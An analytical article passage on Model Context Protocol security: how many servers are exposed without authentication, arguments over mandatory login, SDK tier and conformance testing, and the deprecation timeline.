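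A server that reports the weather or searches public documentation has little to protect, and Anthropic requires OAuth for servers in its directory only if they need authentication. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes a more dangerous kind of server, which requires no credentials from callers but uses its own stored credentials to access a backend system. Anyone who connects to such a server can act with its permissions.

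Some open servers may be traps. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, based on a scan in April 2026, describes a server called `prod-corp-mcp-server` that seemed to expose API keys for 18 machines. Censys concluded it was most likely a honeypot, a fake system set up to attract attackers. But the same scan found about 90 servers with tools named `run_command`, `execute_command` or similar. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, scanners already search the whole internet for open MCP servers.

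Later counts give quite different shares. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) uses data from AllMCPs, a directory that contacts the servers it lists. On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of the directory's 8,774 hosted servers (53%) returned their full list of tools without a login. Another 34% required OAuth, and 6% an API key.

The rise from 41% to 53% does not show that security got worse. A directory mostly lists servers that someone wants others to find, and many of those are meant for the public. An internet scan also finds forgotten tests and internal servers exposed by mistake. AllMCPs also checked only whether a server would list its tools, and a server may list them for everyone but still require a key to call one.

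Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth in July 2026. This figure is much higher, but it includes servers protected by API keys, so it is not comparable to either count of open servers. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of measurement had disappeared three days later, so two counts made months apart may describe largely different servers.

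### Should login be mandatory?

A server that accepts requests without authorization does not violate the Model Context Protocol specification, whose July 2026 version still states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Web-based servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the specification's rules for it, and stdio servers SHOULD NOT. A web-based server that uses a fixed API key instead of OAuth therefore departs only from a recommendation.

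One argument for a mandatory login is the customer database, which its operator never meant to publish. A server that refused to start without a login would have revealed the mistake at once. Developers also tend to keep their platform's defaults. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, compared servers from the project's official registry with servers hosted by the company Smithery, which puts a login in front of everything it hosts. Of the 20 reachable registry servers, 7 were open. None of the 56 reachable Smithery servers was open, although 3 of them failed to connect properly. Sohail acknowledges that more careful developers may choose Smithery, but the platform-wide default is a simpler explanation.

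A rule for every MCP server would make no sense, because an attacker cannot reach a stdio server over the network, as Smithery points out. The realistic proposal is a rule for web-based servers, and there are good objections to that as well:

- Public information services would need a login that protects nothing.
- If anyone can register a client and create an account, a login does little to keep strangers out.
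- The 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested all had a login, and all had flaws.
- A login also shuts out people who check servers for poisoned tool descriptions. Sohail could not scan 63 of the 76 reachable servers for this reason.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The specification could require authentication wherever a server uses stored credentials or private data, or lets callers change something. Under that rule, the customer database would have violated a MUST, while a weather server could stay open. An SDK could not detect which kind of server a developer was building, but it could require the developer to mark a server as public before it accepted connections from other machines, so that leaving out authentication would be a deliberate choice.

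### Tests for SDKs

The project cannot inspect every server, but it can put pressure on its own SDKs. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed ranking them in three tiers so that users would know what support to expect. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
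| New protocol features | Before the version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No deadline |

A vulnerability counts as critical if its severity is 7.0 or higher. The TypeScript SDK's missing audience check, rated medium, and the Ruby SDK's DNS rebinding flaw, rated 6.9, would therefore have had no deadline. The project measures repair time from when someone puts a priority label on an issue, so the figure may not cover flaws that researchers report privately.

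An SDK can lose its tier if it keeps failing tests for four weeks. For Tier 1, a single failed test is enough. Losing a tier is publicly embarrassing, but people can still use the SDK. The tier system does not cover unofficial libraries or the servers that developers build.

The tests come from the project's conformance suite. According to the Model Context Protocol instructions, the suite tests a client by starting a server that behaves in a particular way, connecting the client to it and checking the messages the client sends. It tests a server by connecting to it and sending requests. Anyone can run the suite on their own software, but doing so is optional.

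The Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-2484 requires each proposal to have a conformance test, which its prototype must pass before the proposal can become final. Before this rule, an SDK could in theory get a perfect conformance score while lacking major new features. The rule does not apply to proposals that were already final, and a failed check on a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning.

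The tests do cover some security requirements, especially for login. One tests whether the client rejects login information that names a different MCP server. In February, felixweinberger (2026) pointed out in *fix* that the older line of the Python SDK didn't check for this mismatch. According to GitHub, the maintainers added tests for the new issuer rules on 22 May, including one with an issuer that differs only in its formatting.

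Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an official audit from August 2026 in which the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. It failed 38 of the 39 scored login tests. The maintainers had listed these failures as known gaps, and the SDK stayed in Tier 3.

But a good score is weak evidence of security. SEP-2484 requires security tests only for the binding rules in each proposal, and it exempts advice on hardening software. In May, the suite could not yet run a complete login against an authorization server, so the maintainers left out two issuer rules for those servers. Tests of experimental features do not count towards a tier either, and this excludes the tasks feature, which let clients read each other's results in two SDKs.

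Under the audit instructions reproduced by skills.sh, skipped client tests alone should not block a higher tier, even though many of the login rules apply to clients.

The suite runs against an example program, and whoever writes that program chooses its settings. A test can therefore show that an SDK supports a check, but not that the check is on by default, which matters for the autumn fixes that developers have to switch on. A test can also fail even though the SDK supports the check. In the draft TypeScript change for the issuer rule, the Model Context Protocol developers kept the new tests on a list of expected failures because the example client did not yet pass the issuer to the SDK.

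Conformance tests can only check an SDK against rules that exist. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), released on 20 May, describes gaps that need attention before anyone uses the protocol in security-critical environments. The weaknesses that TechInformed lists from this guidance include gaps in managing tokens over their lifetime and limited audit logging. In both areas, MCP relies largely on recommendations, such as those on short-lived tokens and on logging the use of stdio.

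### A year or more of old behaviour

The Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, SEP-2596, keeps even a risky feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the project decides to abandon it. Earlier practice was much less predictable. The maintainers once removed a feature after a single version without warning, but they described an old web transport as deprecated for more than a year without giving an end date.

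The twelve months cover two release cycles, one for SDK maintainers to support the replacement and one for other developers to adopt it. During that time, Tier 1 SDKs MUST mark the feature as deprecated and SHOULD warn developers whose programs use it. Even after that, the feature is removed only if the core maintainers decide to remove it while preparing a version. At the time of the July release, the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features listed no removals under the policy.

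The wait to remove Dynamic Client Registration will probably be longer than a year, because the maintainers can remove it only in a version released on or after 28 July 2027. The next version, planned for March 2027, is too early. If the project keeps to its six-month cycle, the first version that could remove it will come out around the end of September 2027.

The policy allows faster removal, after at least ninety days, if a feature poses an active security risk. This requires a published advisory or known attacks, and no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Open registration has led to published CVEs, but it probably does not qualify because an authorization server can reduce the risk by restricting return addresses.

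SDKs may keep a feature for older connections after it leaves the specification, as they have with sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the Python SDK still supports, with warnings, all five features that the July version retired. This spares developers sudden failures but also lets them put off the change.

It is hard to tell how many servers have moved to newer versions. In Censys' April scan, 89.4% of 12,520 services reported the March 2025 version, and fewer than 2% reported either of the two later ones. But under the old handshake, a server must reply with the version the client requests if it supports that version. Censys mistook the March 2025 version for the latest, so its scanner probably requested it, and many of those servers may also have supported newer versions.
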